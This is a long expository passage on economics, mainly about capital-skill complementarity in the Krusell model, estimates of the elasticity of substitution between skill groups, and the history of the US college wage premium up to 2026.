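It is tempting to conclude that new equipment makes unskilled workers poorer. In the Krusell model, at the published estimates, it raises their wage, but by less than it raises the wage of skilled workers. The marginal product of an unskilled hour is:

w_L = (1−α)μ × A B^α × A_L^θ × L^(θ−1) × Q^(1−α−θ)

Equipment appears only inside Q, the combined output of the composite and unskilled labour. More equipment raises Q, and whether this raises or lowers the unskilled wage depends on the sign of 1−α−θ. A one per cent rise in Q makes unskilled labour scarcer relative to Q, which raises its wage by 1−θ, or 0.60 per cent. But the same buildings are also spread over more activity, which lowers the wage by α, or 0.12 per cent. The net effect is a rise of 1−α−θ, or 0.48 per cent.

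More equipment therefore raises the unskilled wage only if 1−α exceeds θ, a condition that the estimates of 0.883 and 0.401 easily satisfy. Equipment would cut the unskilled wage only if the elasticity of substitution between unskilled labour and the composite were above 8.5, about five times the estimate of 1.67. Violante writes that equipment always raises the unskilled wage in this model, but this is strictly true only without structures, when the condition reduces to θ being below 1.

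Suppose equipment grows by 10 per cent while all other inputs stay the same, the composite accounts for 60 per cent of Q, and s is 0.3. The composite then grows by 3 per cent and Q by 1.8 per cent. The unskilled wage rises by about 0.9 per cent, the skilled wage by about 3.6 per cent and the premium by 2.7 per cent.

The word "substitute" causes part of the confusion. Cheaper equipment leads firms to hire fewer unskilled hours if wages and output stay fixed, and in that sense equipment replaces unskilled workers. But if hours stay fixed, more equipment raises output and the unskilled wage with it. The Krusell function has both properties, because the first concerns how firms would produce a given output and the second what people earn when everyone still has work and the economy produces more.

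Actual wages at the bottom did much worse than this. *The Effects of Technical Change on Labor Market Inequalities* (Hornstein, Krusell and Violante, 2004) reports that the real wage of American men at the 10th percentile fell by 30 per cent between 1970 and 1990. This figure is not directly comparable with the model's unskilled wage, which is an average that includes better-paid people with the same schooling. Still, Violante treats the stagnation of real unskilled wages as a challenge to the hypothesis. Looking only at the premium would miss this problem, because a model can match the ratio of two wages while getting both wrong.

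Violante suggests three ways to reconcile the model with these wages. Productivity in making consumer goods may have stagnated while productivity in making equipment rose, which would have held back everyone's pay. The falling real value of the minimum wage may have lowered pay at the bottom. Or the production function may combine the inputs in the wrong order. Violante gives an alternative in which equipment and unskilled labour are perfect substitutes for each other:

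Y = A B^α H^β [κE + (1−κ)L]^(1−α−β)

Here β is the share of income going to skilled workers. More equipment now raises the skilled wage and lowers the unskilled wage in absolute terms, because each machine does the work of some number of unskilled hours, and machines and unskilled workers share the same buildings and skilled workers. The skill premium can therefore rise whether unskilled workers become better or worse off, and finding out which has happened requires evidence on the level of their wages.

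### How this differs from skill-biased technical change

Violante points out that, in the model without equipment, an elasticity of 1.4 implies that graduates' productivity relative to that of other workers grew by more than 10 per cent a year between 1963 and 1987. Violante calls this residual trend a "black box". Krusell and colleagues replaced it with equipment per skilled worker, which statisticians can measure without using data on the premium. They also assumed that the efficiency of the two types of worker had no trend of its own, so in their model any long-run rise in demand for skill has to come from equipment.

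McAdam and Willman describe the difference using isoquants, curves that show all the combinations of inputs that produce the same output. Technical change that makes skilled workers more productive shifts the isoquants. Complementarity concerns their curvature, which reflects how easily firms can substitute one input for another. It can raise the skill premium without shifting the isoquants, because firms choose a different mix of inputs when equipment becomes cheaper.

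The technical change that starts this process takes place in the industries that make equipment. An improvement in chip manufacturing that favours neither skilled nor unskilled workers in the chip factory can, by making computers cheaper, raise the relative pay of graduates in the banks and hospitals that buy them. Capital-skill complementarity is therefore one explanation of how technical change becomes skill-biased.

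An unexplained trend towards skill could continue however much firms invest. Under capital-skill complementarity, though, demand for skill grows more slowly when firms accumulate equipment more slowly, and Violante notes that equipment prices have fallen more slowly since 2010. A tax on equipment would also reduce the skill premium, because firms would buy less equipment.

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had suggested another link between technology and skill in 1966, arguing that educated people are quicker to learn and adopt new methods. On that view, the skill premium rises while a technology is new and falls back once other workers have learned to use it. In the Krusell model, skilled workers gain from using equipment, so the effect lasts as long as the equipment does. Violante cites a 2003 study by Hyunbae Chun, which compared American industries by the age and quantity of their information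 technology and concluded that use mattered more than adoption.

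## Evidence from national wage and education data

Skill-biased technical change and capital-skill complementarity are both explanations of growing demand for graduates. Katz and Murphy first checked whether the wage data could be explained without growing demand. Relative wages could have changed only because some groups of workers became more plentiful and others scarcer, while employers' demand for each group stayed the same.

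They took wages and quantities of labour from two different samples of the March surveys. To compare wages for the same kind of worker from year to year, they kept only full-time employees who had been in the labour force for at least 39 weeks of the year. They left out the self-employed and anyone earning less than $67 a week in 1982 dollars, which was half the minimum wage for a 40-hour week. The survey doesn't record exact earnings above a ceiling, so they assigned people above it 1.45 times the ceiling. For quantities, they counted the hours of everybody who had worked at least one week, including part-timers and the self-employed, since all those hours add to the supply of labour.

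### Could changes in supply explain wages alone?

If demand is stable and there are only two groups of workers, the relative wage of the group whose relative supply grows must fall. With many groups, this need not hold for each one, because a group's wage also depends on how many close substitutes it has. But if production has diminishing returns and demand has not shifted, theory implies that the sum across groups of each group's change in relative wage times its change in relative supply cannot be positive.

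Katz and Murphy calculated this sum for 64 groups, defined by sex, four levels of education and eight bands of experience. To reduce the effect of measurement error, they averaged wages and supplies over five-year periods centred on 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 and 1985. Each figure below compares two of those periods.

| Later period | Compared with 1965 | Compared with 1970 | Compared with 1975 | Compared with 1980 |
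|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.013 | | | |
| 1975 | −0.113 | −0.108 | | |
| 1980 | −0.089 | −0.161 | −0.004 | |
| 1985 | 0.381 | 0.170 | 0.222 | 0.142 |

Five of the six comparisons between 1965 and 1980 are negative, as they should be if demand was stable, and the sixth is small enough to be sampling error. All four comparisons with 1985 are positive, which means that the groups that grew fastest also tended to gain most in pay, so demand for them must have risen.

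Demand for graduates could have risen steadily before 1980 and still produced the negative figures, because the supply of graduates grew so fast in the 1970s. To allow for this, Katz and Murphy removed a straight-line trend from each group's wages and supplies and repeated the calculation. Eight of the ten sums were then negative, and the largest positive one, 0.014, was for 1980 to 1985. Steady growth in demand can therefore account for nearly everything in the table, although demand for women and educated workers may have grown somewhat faster in the 1980s.

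### Katz and Murphy's regression

Katz and Murphy used the equation with two skill types to measure how strongly supply affects the premium. Under their weighting of dropouts and workers with some college, 100 pay-adjusted hours from each of the four education groups would amount to 262 hours of high school equivalents and 124 hours of college equivalents. They measured the premium by averaging the ratio of college to high school wages over sixteen combinations of sex and experience, again with fixed weights.

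Demand is not observable, so they assumed that it had grown along a straight line. Fitting the equation to the 25 years gave:

**ln(w_H/w_L) = constant − 0.709 ln(H/L) + 0.033 × year**

The standard errors are 0.150 for the supply coefficient and 0.007 for the trend. The equation accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in the premium. Since the coefficient on supply is −1/σ, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/0.709, or about 1.41.

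Relative supply grew by an average of 4.5 per cent a year, which on its own would have lowered the premium by 0.709 × 4.5, or 3.2 per cent a year. The trend raised it by 3.3 per cent a year. These effects almost cancel, and the premium did have almost no trend over the period as a whole. The estimate of σ therefore comes from fluctuations around the trend, above all the rapid growth of supply in the 1970s, when the premium fell.

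If the trend consists only of growth in the productivity of skilled relative to unskilled labour, then 0.033 equals (σ−1)/σ times the growth of A_H/A_L. With σ at 1.41, A_H/A_L would have to grow by 0.033/0.29, or about 11 log points a year. The productivity of an hour of graduate work relative to an hour of high school work would then have risen about fifteenfold between 1963 and 1987. That is implausible, so either much of the trend reflects something else or the estimate of σ is too low.

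The fit is also poor from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) fitted the same model to a century of data in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* and also found a poor fit in these years. They suggest that union wage gains and minimum wage increases held the premium down in the late 1970s. It then rose sharply in the early 1980s.

Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of their own elasticity estimate, which used 25 observations that are not independent. One year's premium is usually close to the previous year's, so 25 consecutive years contain much less information than 25 unrelated ones. Even if the standard error is right, the 95 per cent range for the coefficient runs from about −0.40 to −1.02, which corresponds to a σ between about 1.0 and 2.5.

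The straight-line trend is a further weakness. If growth in demand for graduates slowed in the 1970s and sped up in the 1980s, some of the effect of demand would appear in the regression as an effect of supply, and the estimate of σ would be too low. Katz and Murphy compared the trend with shifts in employment between industries and occupations, which favoured graduates by about 10 per cent in each of the two periods. But they warned that this measure probably overstates the growth of demand in the 1970s and understates it in the 1980s.

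### Younger and older graduates

The national average college wage premium hides large differences by age. Card and Lemieux's *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men* (2001) found that the gap between college and high school wages had doubled over 30 years for younger American men but stayed nearly constant for older men. Technology that makes all graduates more productive would raise the premium at every age, so it cannot explain this difference by itself.

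Their explanation is that workers of different ages are imperfect substitutes even when they have the same education. A 28-year-old accountant competes more with other young accountants than with the senior partners. The model builds the total supply of graduates from age groups using a second CES function, and does the same for high school workers. For age group j, the premium is then:

**ln(w_Hj/w_Lj) = constant for group j + demand − (1/σ) ln(H/L) − (1/σ_A) [ln(H_j/L_j) − ln(H/L)]**

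Here σ_A is the elasticity of substitution between age groups with the same education. The third term is the effect of national supply, as before. The new last term depends on whether graduates are more plentiful in this age group than in the workforce as a whole. If σ_A is infinite, the last term disappears and the premium changes equally at all ages.

In the working-paper version, which uses American data for 1959 to 1995, Card and Lemieux estimate that σ_A, the elasticity of substitution between age groups, is about 5 and that σ, the elasticity between education groups, is about 2.5. At that value of σ_A, if the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 log points more in one age group than nationally, that group's graduate wage premium falls by about 2 log points relative to the national premium.

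The growth of education had slowed for the cohorts who were young when the premium rose. Autor, Goldin and Katz calculate that average schooling increased by 0.79 years per decade for Americans born between 1876 and 1951, barely changed for those born between 1951 and 1966, and then grew again more slowly. Young graduates in the 1980s therefore faced less competition from graduates their own age than if the earlier trend had continued. Card and Lemieux found similar slowdowns in the United Kingdom and Canada, where the wage gap also widened for younger relative to older men.

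*Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2005) extended the analysis to 2005 and obtained a somewhat lower σ_A of about 3.55. Between 1980 and 2005 the premium rose by 29.9 log points for workers with less than ten years of experience and by 23.0 for those with 20 to 29 years, a difference of 6.9. Relative supply grew by 26.7 log points less in the younger group. With σ_A at 3.55, this gap in supply growth implies a difference of 26.7/3.55 = 7.5 log points in the premium's rise, slightly more than the observed 6.9.

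Comparing age groups in the same year gives better evidence for an effect of supply than the national regression, because it removes any change in demand that affects all age groups equally. The comparison would mislead if the new technology particularly favoured young graduates, who may have found computers easier to learn. It also provides little information about σ itself, because national supply is the same for every age group. The effect of national supply still has to be estimated from changes over time, with an assumed trend in demand.

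### The slowdown in demand after 1992

Autor, Katz and Kearney also tested whether the original regression could predict later wages. They first repeated it for 1963 to 1987 with slightly different methods, which gave a σ of 1.57 and a trend of 2.6 per cent a year. They then used this equation to predict the premium up to 2005. The predictions were close until 1992, except in the late 1970s. After 1992, the supply of graduates continued to grow slowly, so the equation predicted a steep rise in the premium, but the actual rise was much smaller.

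Allowing the trend to change in 1992 removes most of the error and gives a σ of 1.62, but it implies that demand for graduates grew more slowly while firms were still investing heavily in computers. This does not fit well with the view that computers were driving demand. Autor, Katz and Kearney added unemployment, which was low in the late 1990s, and the real minimum wage, but each reduced the slowdown only a little. In the conference slides *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz cites a 2024 study by Vogel in which including the minimum wage makes the slowdown smaller.

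Part of the problem may come from treating everyone with a degree as one type of worker. In a model with only skilled and unskilled workers, the wages of people with postgraduate degrees should stay roughly constant relative to those of people with only a four-year degree. They did until about 1987, but between 1988 and 2005 the pay of men with postgraduate degrees rose by 14.2 log points more than that of men with only a four-year degree.

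A longer series gives a better idea of how unusual the slowdown was. Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated the equation for 1914 to 2017 and again found a σ of 1.62, with a supply coefficient of −0.619 and a standard error of 0.077. They allowed the demand trend to change in 1959 and 1992. They calculated the growth of demand by adding 1.62 times the change in the premium to the growth of supply. The table gives average annual changes in all three, in log points.

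| | 1914–1939 | 1939–1959 | 1959–1979 | 1979–1999 | 1999–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College premium | −0.56 | −0.51 | 0.07 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Relative supply | 2.57 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| Relative demand | 1.66 | 1.80 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 2.28 |

Demand for graduates grew in every period. It grew fastest between 1979 and 1999, but only slightly faster than in the previous two decades, when supply kept up. The biggest change after 1979 was that the supply of graduates grew more slowly.

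Autor, Goldin and Katz compare 1939 to 1979, when the wage premium fell by 0.22 log points a year, with 1979 to 2017, when it rose by 0.72, a swing of 0.94. Growth in the relative supply of skilled labour also slowed by 0.94 log points a year between the two periods. Dividing this slowdown by the elasticity of substitution, 1.62, gives an effect on the premium of 0.58, or 62 per cent of the swing. Faster growth of demand accounts for the other 38 per cent. Katz, with data up to 2023, attributes about three quarters of the swing to supply and one quarter to demand.

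The long series is less informative than its length suggests. It has only four observations before 1963, and the change in supply from 1914 to 1939 comes from Iowa data alone. The premium also fell in the 1940s by far more than the equation predicts, which Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute to strong unions, scarce labour and government pressure on wages. A model whose demand trend may change in 1959 and 1992 can also fit many different paths of the premium. But the effect of supply hardly differs before and after 1949, so a single σ is at least reasonable for the whole century.

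### The dispute over the elasticity of substitution

Each of these calculations depends on σ. *Aggregate elasticity of substitution between skills* notes that most existing estimates use only American data and are close to 1.6. The wider literature is much less consistent. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) collected 729 estimates from 76 studies and found that only about a third were between 1 and 2. The median was 1.41, the same as Katz and Murphy's estimate, and the mean was 1.9 after limiting the influence of extreme values. The estimates ranged from −437 to 1,000. Most researchers estimate 1/σ and then invert it, so a coefficient near zero becomes an enormous elasticity.

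Havranek and colleagues looked for two biases:

- Publication bias arises when researchers or journals prefer results that are statistically significant and have the expected sign. The published average then differs from the average of all results obtained.
- Attenuation bias arises when researchers measure the explanatory variable with error. Random errors in the supply of graduates make its effect on wages look weaker than it is, which pushes 1/σ towards zero and σ upwards.

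In 2021 they examined publication bias in estimates of σ. They argued that researchers tend not to report estimates that are negative or close to zero, which makes the published mean too high. Correcting for this lowered the mean from 1.9 to about 1. Estimates obtained by inverting 1/σ were on average 1.5 higher than direct estimates of σ, which they took as a sign of attenuation bias. After adjusting for both biases and for differences in method, they put σ for the United States at 0.6 to 0.9.

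The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It measured the biases in 1/σ, the coefficient that most researchers estimate. Insignificant coefficients are usually small, and a small coefficient means a large σ, so if researchers leave insignificant results unreported, the literature is missing high elasticities. Attenuation bias works in the other direction, but publication bias was larger. The corrected mean of σ is 4, with a lower bound of 2.

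An invented example shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Suppose the true value of 1/σ is 0.5, so σ is 2, and three equally precise studies, all published, differ only by chance. By the usual approximation, the standard error of σ is the standard error of the coefficient divided by the coefficient squared.

| | Estimate of 1/σ | Standard error | Implied σ | Standard error of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
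| First study | 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Second study | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Third study | 0.3 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Without publication bias, estimates should be unrelated to their standard errors, as the estimates of 1/σ are in the example. But after they are inverted to get σ, the largest estimates have the largest standard errors, which is the pattern publication bias would produce. A common correction fits a line through the estimates and takes its value at a standard error of zero. Applied to the three values of σ, it gives about 1.1 instead of 2, even though no estimates were withheld.

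This effect probably explains much of the reversal, and it is a good reason to prefer the 2024 version. The evidence for attenuation in the 2021 version was also weaker than it looked. The direct estimates come mostly from regressing the quantity of skilled labour on its wage, and errors in measuring wages bias those estimates of σ downward. This bias may account for some of the gap of 1.5.

But the figure of 4 is a corrected mean for a literature covering many countries and methods, not a new estimate for the United States. The range of 0.6 to 0.9 was specifically American. The published version finds lower elasticities in developing countries, which suggests that the figure for rich countries might be above 4.

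### What each elasticity implies about demand

The history of relative demand inferred from the century of wage and supply data depends on σ. The table below repeats the calculation by Autor, Goldin and Katz with σ set to 0.75, the middle of the 2021 range, and to 2 and 4, the 2024 values. It shows the growth of relative demand in log points a year.

| | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1.62 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
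| 1914–1939 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1979–1999 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 1999–2017 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

With σ at 0.75, growth in demand for graduates peaked before 1979, so there is no later acceleration for computers to explain. With σ at 4, the growth rate almost doubled after 1979, in the early decades of the personal computer, and then fell by more than half after 1999, while computers kept improving. Under all three higher values of σ, demand grew fastest between 1979 and 1999 and more slowly afterwards, but the size of the change depends on the value used.

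Supply's contribution depends just as much on the elasticity of substitution, σ. After 1979 the annual growth of supply fell by 0.94 log points and that of the premium rose by the same amount, so the slowdown in supply explains a share 1/σ of the change in the premium's growth. That share is 62 per cent at an elasticity of 1.62, half at 2 and a quarter at 4. At 0.75 it is 133 per cent, which means that the growth of demand slowed as well. Slower growth in Americans' education is therefore the main reason for the premium's rise only if σ is below 2.

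The implied growth in graduates' relative productivity, A_H/A_L, looks more plausible when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is high. If changes in A_H/A_L caused all of the demand shift from 1979 to 1999, the ratio had to grow by 6.8 log points a year with σ at 1.62 but by only 2.3 with σ at 4. With σ at 0.75, it would have had to fall by about 13 log points a year, because when σ is below 1, a gain in graduates' relative productivity lowers their relative pay. An elasticity that low is hard to reconcile with skill-biased technical change unless the change consisted of work moving from unskilled to skilled workers. In Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, a larger supply of graduates eventually raises their wage premium if σ is above 2.

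National data on wages and supplies cannot determine the elasticity σ, because any value fits them exactly once demand is free to vary. An elasticity of 4 implies a coefficient of −0.25, nearly five standard errors from the estimate of −0.619 by Autor, Goldin and Katz, but their standard error is valid only if demand followed smooth trends with two changes of pace. An economist who believes the elasticity is 4 would reply that demand surged in the 1980s and that the regression wrongly attributes the effect of that surge to supply. Comparisons between age groups favour a substantial effect of supply within cohorts, but they do not determine the elasticity either. A value between about 1.5 and 2.5 seems most reasonable, with the higher end more likely than economists thought before the 2024 study.

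### The college premium since 2000

The premium nearly stopped rising around 2000. It grew by only 0.2 log points a year between 1999 and 2017, against 1.2 in the previous two decades. In 2017 the log premium in the series by Autor, Goldin and Katz was 0.674, so college graduates, including those with postgraduate degrees, earned about 1.96 times as much as high school graduates, up from about 1.49 times in 1979.

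Faster growth in the supply of graduates does not explain why the college wage premium levelled off. The Minneapolis Fed's *What Happened to the College Wage Premium* points out that supply was growing both in the 1980s, when the premium rose, and in the 2010s, when it was flat. In the series by Autor, Goldin and Katz, supply grew slightly more slowly after 1999. Either demand must have weakened or the relation between supply and demand must have changed.

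The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis favours the second possibility. The standard model overestimates the recent premium by a wide margin, which the bank takes as evidence that firms now find it easier to substitute other workers for graduates. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025), a working paper from the San Francisco Fed, also allows the parameters of the production function to change over time, and separates workers by age and sex because women are a growing share of graduate workers. Such models can fit the plateau better than the standard model. But a rise in σ and a slowdown in demand have similar effects on the premium, so they are difficult to tell apart with one observation a year.

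The Cleveland Fed (2025) attributes the change to technology. It estimates that the efficiency of graduates relative to other workers grew much less than earlier studies had found, and has not grown since about 2000. If technology stays neutral between the two groups and the share of graduates in employment continues to rise, the graduate wage premium should decline over the coming decades.

The newest figures show that the college wage premium has already begun to fall. They come from a study of household survey data up to 2026. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces its abstract. The log premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, or from about 1.87 to 1.78 times the high school wage. These levels are not directly comparable with the 0.674 reported by Autor, Goldin and Katz, who used the survey's March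 data, because the study uses its outgoing rotation groups. The study concludes that relative demand for graduates has fallen, the first sustained fall in a series going back to 1914.

That conclusion also depends on σ. The premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year. If relative supply continued to grow at its 1999–2017 pace of 1.96 log points a year, an elasticity of 1.62 implies that relative demand fell by only 0.1 log points a year. With an elasticity of 4 it fell by 3.1, and with 0.75 it was still growing by 1.0. Slower growth in supply would make the fall in demand larger. In every case demand grew more slowly than in 1999–2017, so it is more certain that demand growth weakened than that demand fell.

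Four years is also a short and unusual period. Katz found that the premium had already departed from the model's prediction after the pandemic, and listed remote work among graduates, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons. Remote work could lower graduates' wages without lowering demand for them, if they accept less pay to work at home. A shortage of workers in restaurants and warehouses could narrow the gap by raising the pay of people without degrees.

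## Estimates of the model with equipment and two skill types

Estimates from national wages and labour supplies depend on an assumed trend in demand. Krusell and colleagues tried to avoid this assumption when they fitted their four-input production function to American data for 1963 to 1992.

### Measuring the stock of equipment

Official statistics record what firms spend on equipment each year. From this spending, economists calculate the stock of equipment by taking the previous year's stock, subtracting depreciation and adding new investment. Ohanian and colleagues, who follow the original method closely, put average depreciation at 14.8 per cent a year for equipment and 2.8 per cent for structures.

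They divide each year's equipment spending by a quality-adjusted price index before adding it to the equipment stock. If firms spend $100 million on computers in each of two years, and the price of a given amount of computing halves in between, the second year's spending adds twice as much equipment as the first. Errors in the price index therefore build up in the stock.

### Three equations to fit

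Krusell and colleagues chose the parameters so that the model would match three things at once:

labour share = (w_H H + w_L L) / Y

wage-bill ratio = w_H H / (w_L L)

expected return on equipment = expected return on structures

The wages on the right of the first two equations are the marginal products that the model implies. The third equation describes investors putting money into both kinds of capital until both earn the same return. This assumes that investors want no extra return for risk and that both kinds of capital are taxed alike.

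Let p be this year's price of equipment in terms of consumer goods and p′ the price that investors expect next year. MP_E and MP_B are next year's marginal products of equipment and structures, and δ_E and δ_B are the depreciation rates. The condition is then:

[MP_E + (1−δ_E) p′] / p = MP_B + (1−δ_B)

At the average depreciation rates above, and with equipment prices falling by 4.3 per cent a year, a dollar of equipment is worth about 82 cents after a year and a dollar of structures about 97 cents. Equipment therefore has to earn almost 16 cents a year more per dollar to be as good an investment. This difference helps to show how much of national income goes to equipment and how much to structures.

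The premium is not one of the three series, but the wage-bill ratio is the premium multiplied by H/L, and H and L are data. A model that matches the wage-bill ratio closely will therefore match the premium too. A good fit to the premium is a real achievement, because it shows that one set of constant parameters can reproduce all these series together, but it is not an independent test of the model.

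### Estimation by simulation

No set of constants fits every year exactly, so the model includes two kinds of random shock. One changes the efficiency of skilled and unskilled workers from year to year, and the other makes next year's equipment price differ from what investors expected.

Hours of work may respond to the efficiency shocks. For example, firms may hire more graduates in a year when graduates are unusually productive, which would bias the estimates. Krusell and colleagues therefore replaced actual hours with hours predicted from a time trend, the capital stocks, the previous year's equipment price and an index of the business cycle.

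They then tried different values of the parameters. For each set of values, a computer drew many random shocks for each year and calculated the three series for every draw. The average of the draws was the model's prediction for that year, and their spread showed how far the actual figure could reasonably be from it. A set scored well if the actual figures were close to the predictions relative to the spread, but a wide spread lowered the score. The estimates are the values with the best score. Econometricians call this method simulated pseudo-maximum likelihood. It is "pseudo" because the score treats the outcomes as normally distributed, which is only roughly true in a model like this.

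The researchers set the size of the efficiency shocks separately, choosing the value that gave the best combined fit to the skill premium and the returns on capital, so the premium directly influenced this step of the estimation. Ohanian and colleagues report that this was done because leaving the size unrestricted produced very large shocks, which helped accommodate erratic equipment prices in the mid-1970s but worsened the fit to the premium.

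### The original results

With the efficiency shocks set to zero, changes in observed inputs could account for "most of the variations" in the premium over 30 years, according to the abstract of the 2000 paper. In their 1997 working paper, Krusell and colleagues had made the slightly stronger claim of "nearly all the variation".

The elasticity of 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour is estimated more precisely than the elasticity of 1.67 between unskilled labour and the equipment-skill composite. The standard error of ρ is 0.048, which gives the first elasticity a 95 per cent range of about 0.63 to 0.71. The published standard error of θ is 0.234, which gives the second a range of about 0.9 to 7. When Ohanian and colleagues repeated the estimation on the original data, they got almost the same θ, 0.412, but a standard error of only 0.015. In both estimations, θ is well above ρ, as complementarity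 requires.

### Equipment or a time trend?

The most serious objection is Acemoglu's 2002 warning, recounted in Taniguchi and Yamada's *ICT Capital–Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality* (2019), that skill-biased technical change makes it hard to identify complementarity from a single country's history. Equipment grew fairly steadily, and any unmeasured demand for skill may have followed a similar trend.

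Suppose equipment per skilled hour grows by a steady 5 per cent a year. The premium then rises by 1.35 log points a year, before any effect of relative supply, under each of these assumptions:

| Effect of 1 per cent more equipment per skilled hour | Unexplained trend, log points a year |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1.35 |

Researchers can distinguish these cases only from departures from steady growth, and 30 years of data contain few such departures. Krusell and colleagues ruled out the last two cases by assuming that the efficiency of each type of worker had no trend.

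The labour share and the returns on capital add information, but interpreting them also requires an assumption about trends. Suppose equipment per skilled hour grows by 4 per cent a year, while income from equipment falls by 2 per cent a year relative to the skilled wage bill. If skilled workers' efficiency is constant, ρ must be −0.5. If their efficiency grows by 2 per cent a year, equipment per unit of effective skilled labour grows by only 2 per cent a year, and ρ must be −1.

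Krusell and colleagues asked how much observed inputs could explain by themselves. Setting the trend to zero suits that question, but it cannot show that nothing else contributed. In a later update, Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2022) came closer to testing the role of unobserved factors. They nearly eliminated the efficiency shocks, setting their standard deviation to 0.0005, and found that the model's main predictions survived, although the returns on the two kinds of capital then differed widely in later years. The model therefore does not need large random shocks to fit the premium. But they did not add a trend, so their test does not answer the objection to setting it to zero.

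Acemoglu also cites work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel showing that computers and other advanced office equipment were a trivial part of the American capital stock until the mid-1990s. He uses this finding as evidence against theories of a computer revolution in the 1970s and 1980s. The finding also makes it harder to read the estimates for 1963 to 1992 as measuring the effect of computers, since "equipment" includes lorries and machine tools.

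### Other prices for equipment

Polgreen and Silos (2008) refitted the model with two other series of equipment prices, one from a 1997 paper by Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell, and the other the revised official series. They still found complementarity with both series, but their estimates of the elasticity of substitution between unskilled labour and equipment were much higher than the original.

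According to Taniguchi and Yamada, the official prices gave a θ close to their own estimate of 0.888, which implies an elasticity of about 9. At that value, a one per cent rise in skilled relative to unskilled hours would lower the premium by only 0.11 per cent through the relative quantity effect, compared with 0.60 per cent at the original estimate. More equipment would also have almost no effect on the unskilled wage, because θ would be about equal to 1−α, where that effect is zero.

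Polgreen and Silos had been harsher in their 2005 working paper, where they wrote that with alternative measures of capital the model predicted premiums that "bear little resemblance to the data". Ohanian and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original study, cite the published article as evidence that complementarity is "extremely robust" to the choice of prices. That is fair if it means only that θ exceeds ρ, but it leaves out the size of the elasticities and the model's fit to the premium. The claim that equipment explains most of the premium depends on both.

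In Taniguchi and Yamada's data for the United States, information and communication equipment per skilled hour grew enormously between the 1970s and the 2000s, but total equipment per skilled hour changed little. If that is right, a version of the Krusell model that treats all equipment alike would have little growth in equipment per skilled hour to explain the skill premium.

### The labour share after 1992

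Data from after 1992 are a better test, because the original estimates could not have been adjusted to fit them. Ohanian and colleagues kept the parameters they had estimated on the original data and used the actual growth of equipment and hours up to 2019. The model predicted the rise in the skill premium until the early 2000s and its slower growth until the mid-2010s, but not its faster rise in the last few years of the data.

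The Krusell model's predictions of the skill premium after 1992 are the best evidence for it in the national data. Katz and Murphy's equation, which has a straight-line trend, predicted much too large a rise. The Krusell model probably did better partly because its complementarity effect weakens as equipment accumulates.

The same parameters fit the labour share badly. They predicted a rise from an average of 69 per cent to about 78 per cent by 2019, but the actual share had fallen. They also failed to keep the expected returns on equipment and structures equal after the 1990s.

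The reason is the low elasticity between equipment and skilled labour. In the Krusell function:

equipment's income / skilled wage bill = constant × (E/(A_H H))^ρ

With ρ at −0.495, doubling equipment per skilled hour lowers the ratio of equipment income to skilled labour income by 29 per cent. After 1992 equipment grew far faster than skilled hours, so skilled workers' share of income rose in the model.

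Ohanian and colleagues checked this by changing one input at a time. When they fixed hours at their 1992 level, the predicted labour share rose even further, because equipment per skilled hour then grew faster. They then slowed or stopped the growth of equipment in two more experiments, which confirmed that the equipment stock caused the problem.

Re-estimating the model on data for 1963 to 2019 brings ρ closer to zero. Doubling equipment per skilled hour now lowers equipment's relative income by 19 per cent instead of 29, so the predicted labour share rises less. The table compares the estimates. The gross labour share is labour's share of all income, and the net share leaves out income that only replaces worn-out capital.

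| | Period | θ | ρ | Elasticity, unskilled labour and composite | Elasticity, equipment and skilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | 1963–92 | 0.401 | −0.495 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Ohanian and colleagues, gross share | 1963–92 | 0.436 | −0.517 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| Ohanian and colleagues, gross share | 1963–2019 | 0.431 | −0.309 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Ohanian and colleagues, net share | 1963–92 | 0.411 | −0.606 | 1.70 | 0.62 |
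| Ohanian and colleagues, net share | 1963–2019 | 0.423 | −0.380 | 1.73 | 0.72 |

On the gross measure, the gap between θ and ρ shrinks from 0.95 to 0.74. A given increase in equipment per skilled hour therefore raises the premium by about a fifth less, if equipment's share of the composite is the same. The new estimates still put the labour share 2 to 4 percentage points too high at the end of the period. Their typical error in fitting the premium for 1963 to 1992 is 6.4 per cent of the average premium, compared with 3.3 per cent for the earlier estimates. The new error is more than half the size of the swings in the premium that Katz and Murphy found in the 1970s and 1980s.

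Using the net share makes sense because equipment now wears out or becomes obsolete faster. Its depreciation rate rose from 13.1 per cent in 1963 to 17.1 per cent in 2019, as firms bought more computers and software. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays 68 in wages and loses 12 to depreciation. Labour receives 68 per cent of gross income and 77 per cent of net income. If depreciation rises to 16 and wages fall to 65, the gross share falls by 3 percentage points but the net share stays at 77 per cent. In the American data, the gross share fell by about 5 percentage points while the net share had no clear trend.

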